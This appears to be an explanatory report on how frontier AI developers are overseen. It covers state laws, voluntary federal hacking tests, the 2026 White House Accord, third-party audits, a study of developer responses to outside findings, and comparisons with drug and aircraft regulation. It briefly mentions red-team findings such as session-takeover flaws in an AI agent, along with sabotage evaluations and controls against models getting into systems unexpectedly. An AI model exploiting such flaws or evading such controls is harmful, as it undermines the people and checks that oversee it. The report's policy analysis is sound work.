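SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework. How effective this threat is depends on what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps such as pausing development, so a prosecutor would find it hard to prove a violation.

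These scores measure written commitments, not what the companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The science is also young, so AI companies shouldn't be expected to match nuclear operators. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the vagueness is avoidable. The frameworks were especially weak on independent oversight inside the companies, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

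To check these promises, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must therefore admit outsiders, but checking compliance is narrower than checking whether models are dangerous. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without testing its models, and a company can easily follow a framework that is vague.

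### Voluntary federal tests

The federal government invites developers to take part in its tests of AI models' hacking abilities but cannot compel them. The tests come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. In early August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the testing framework on time and was discussing the next steps.

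Under the order, national security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model reaches a secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to a first group of trusted partners. The public will not see the test or the threshold, so it will still depend mainly on the developer and on unclassified outside tests for information about a model's hacking ability.

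Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu accepts that this would add time and cost. Independent assessment would improve the government's own decisions but would add little public evidence unless the assessors could publish a summary.

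### The White House Accord

The Accord is broader and less specific. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises "robust internal controls" on its models, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

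Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The administration's AI task force has since put some pressure on the companies. When it started work in October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

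The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the task force agreed on several. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on the board committees is weaker, as the companies only "will aim" to convene them by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

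It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. In September their job was to assess whether the companies' controls worked. In the December statement, it is to "monitor model safety", which could mean much more. The statement describes the controls as a way to monitor models' alignment and stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could therefore satisfy its auditor on these points even if no outsider had tested whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

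Reactions to the Accord differed mainly over whether a voluntary start was better than waiting for a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had previously promised them.

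### Proposals for stronger federal rules

The Accord allows that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Without a law, independent evaluation depends on the "goodwill" of a few companies, in the words of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The paper warns that evaluators who get used to working on a company's terms may come to ask only questions useful to the company.

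One rival proposal is an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested one in July, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

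FINRA depends on its members for money, as an AI standards body might. But most brokers can't deal with the public unless they belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. If an AI body had neither required membership nor government supervision, a company that disliked a result could leave.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants regulation, strong legal liability for AI companies, and measures to change the race between them. Liability would give a developer a financial reason to look for hazards and fix them, but it could also discourage the developer from recording what it finds. It also works poorly for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

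### How often developers respond in public

In the Belfer Center study, published on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to find out whether companies act on what outsiders tell them. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

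They then classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The 909 findings not classed as adverse were not necessarily reassuring, since a finding was excluded if it did not identify a particular model or developer.

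The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and state explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

Governments did little more. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

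A developer that retrains its safeguards the day after reading a tester's report still counts as not having responded if it tells only the tester, or if it announces the new safeguard without crediting anybody. The 86% is therefore not the share of serious problems that companies ignored. Companies sometimes have a good reason for silence, since a detailed notice about a repaired safeguard can help attackers find similar weaknesses. A company may also have replaced the model by the time the report appeared, or already have been working on the problem.

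The definition could also make companies look better than they are, because it counts any documented mitigation, even if nobody has shown that it worked. Researchers could learn more by repeating the original tests on each company's later models. If the problems had mostly disappeared, the companies' silence would matter much less. The study gives strong evidence that outsiders can't tell what happens to most of their findings, but only weak evidence that companies do nothing about them.

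Some findings did lead to changes. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that an attack devised by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching the specific weakness.

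Both cases concern security or safeguards, where a company can often fix a flaw quickly and has no reason to be embarrassed about thanking whoever found it. It is harder for a developer to act on a finding that its model is more capable than it thought, because it could have to give up much more in response.

Outsiders have also changed the developers' evidence. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its 2025 sabotage report, and the reviewers of gpt-oss got OpenAI to rerun its models on a corrected test. Neither change would count under the Belfer Center's definition, because each company improved its account of the model without improving the model.

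### What regulators add for drugs and aircraft

Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers also run most of the tests on their own products, but the regulator's role is different. The table compares American practice in both industries with the usual position of a frontier AI developer.

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | The company submits its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The manufacturer agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how it will show that the design is safe | The developer chooses its tests and can change them |
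| Data | The FDA gets results for individual patients and can redo the analysis | The FAA can review test data and witness tests | The developer decides what evaluators see |
| Inspection | The FDA inspects trial sites and factories | The FAA inspects factories | Evaluators enter on terms they negotiate with the developer |
| Response to problems | Companies are expected to answer inspectors' written observations within 15 business days | The FAA can make repairs compulsory | Developers have no general duty to answer evaluators |
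| Refusal | The FDA can refuse approval | The FAA can withhold certification or ground a fleet | Developers need no approval before release |

A plan fixed in advance would address the most common complaint about system cards. A drug company that must name its main measure of success before a trial can't switch to a more flattering one afterwards without the regulator noticing. McCaslin and colleagues propose registering the decisive scores for AI tests in advance, which would impose the same constraint. Access to individual results would also help, because a regulator could check how a company had graded long or ambiguous answers.

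A regulator's power to refuse approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A drug company, for example, must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay critical of evaluation organizations, argues that these organizations have this backwards, because they let companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. That describes American policy well. But a regulator that demanded proof of safety would need a standard of proof, and nobody has agreed on one for frontier models. Without one, it might have to refuse every model, which some of those most worried about AI would welcome, or approve models on weak evidence.

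Strong regulatory powers don't guarantee good oversight. Industry sponsorship still affects published drug research. The FAA had delegated some certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the aircraft's flight-control software. The FAA had relied on Boeing for expertise and information, as AI evaluators now rely on developers. But the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed the problem, and no evaluator has comparable power over an AI model.

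AI would also be harder to regulate this way than drugs are. An approved drug keeps the same chemical formula, but a developer may change a model and its safeguards several times in a few months. Drug trials measure outcomes in patients, but nobody can run a trial of a biological attack, so an AI regulator that copied the FDA's procedures could still have to rely on the kind of indirect evidence that developers use.

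### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many contributors include Casper, is the most developed attempt to adapt these practices. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much trust an audit deserves, based on how much private information the auditors saw and how much they had to take the company's word for.

| Level | What the audit can support |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions about a particular system after a limited period of work, relying heavily on information from the company |
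| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on the company's statements |
| AAL-3 | Stronger assurance, with fewer assumptions than AAL-2; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible |

AAL-1 matched the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's autumn study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, since it covered research across the company and drew on extensive internal data.

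Stating an audit's level would tell readers how much the auditor examined, which the word "audit" alone does not. Two auditors might both find no serious problem, one after a week of testing a model through an ordinary interface and the other after months of checking the company's records. Only the second audit would give readers much evidence about the company as a whole, but under the Accord a company could hire either auditor.

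The paper also proposes rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies couldn't seek out a lenient auditor. They would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. An audit's conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

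Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that would probably do such audits, so they have an interest in increasing demand for this work. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that auditing requires good safety standards and strong incentives for companies to meet them. The levels provide neither, and they don't give auditors the power to stop a release.

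### When developers think outside assessment is appropriate

The developers' own position is more cautious. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, says outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model by their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The forum thinks outside work can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because the company's own teams know its systems best. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly described outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

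The forum gives sensible reasons not to repeat every test. Full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, can expose trade secrets, and may not give the same results because models' answers vary between runs. The forum therefore suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as when a model narrowly misses the threshold for autonomous AI research. Anthropic was in almost this position in August, and METR's review showed how useful a second opinion could be.

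Under this approach, however, the developer decides when outsiders come in and how deeply they look. The Frontier Model Forum thinks limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, but the main evidence of that distance is the developer's own tests. If poor elicitation makes those tests underestimate a model, the developer will conclude that the model needs little outside scrutiny, and the mistake is likely to go unnoticed. A few outside tests of models that seem safe, chosen by someone other than the developer, would take much less work than repeating everything and could catch some of these errors.
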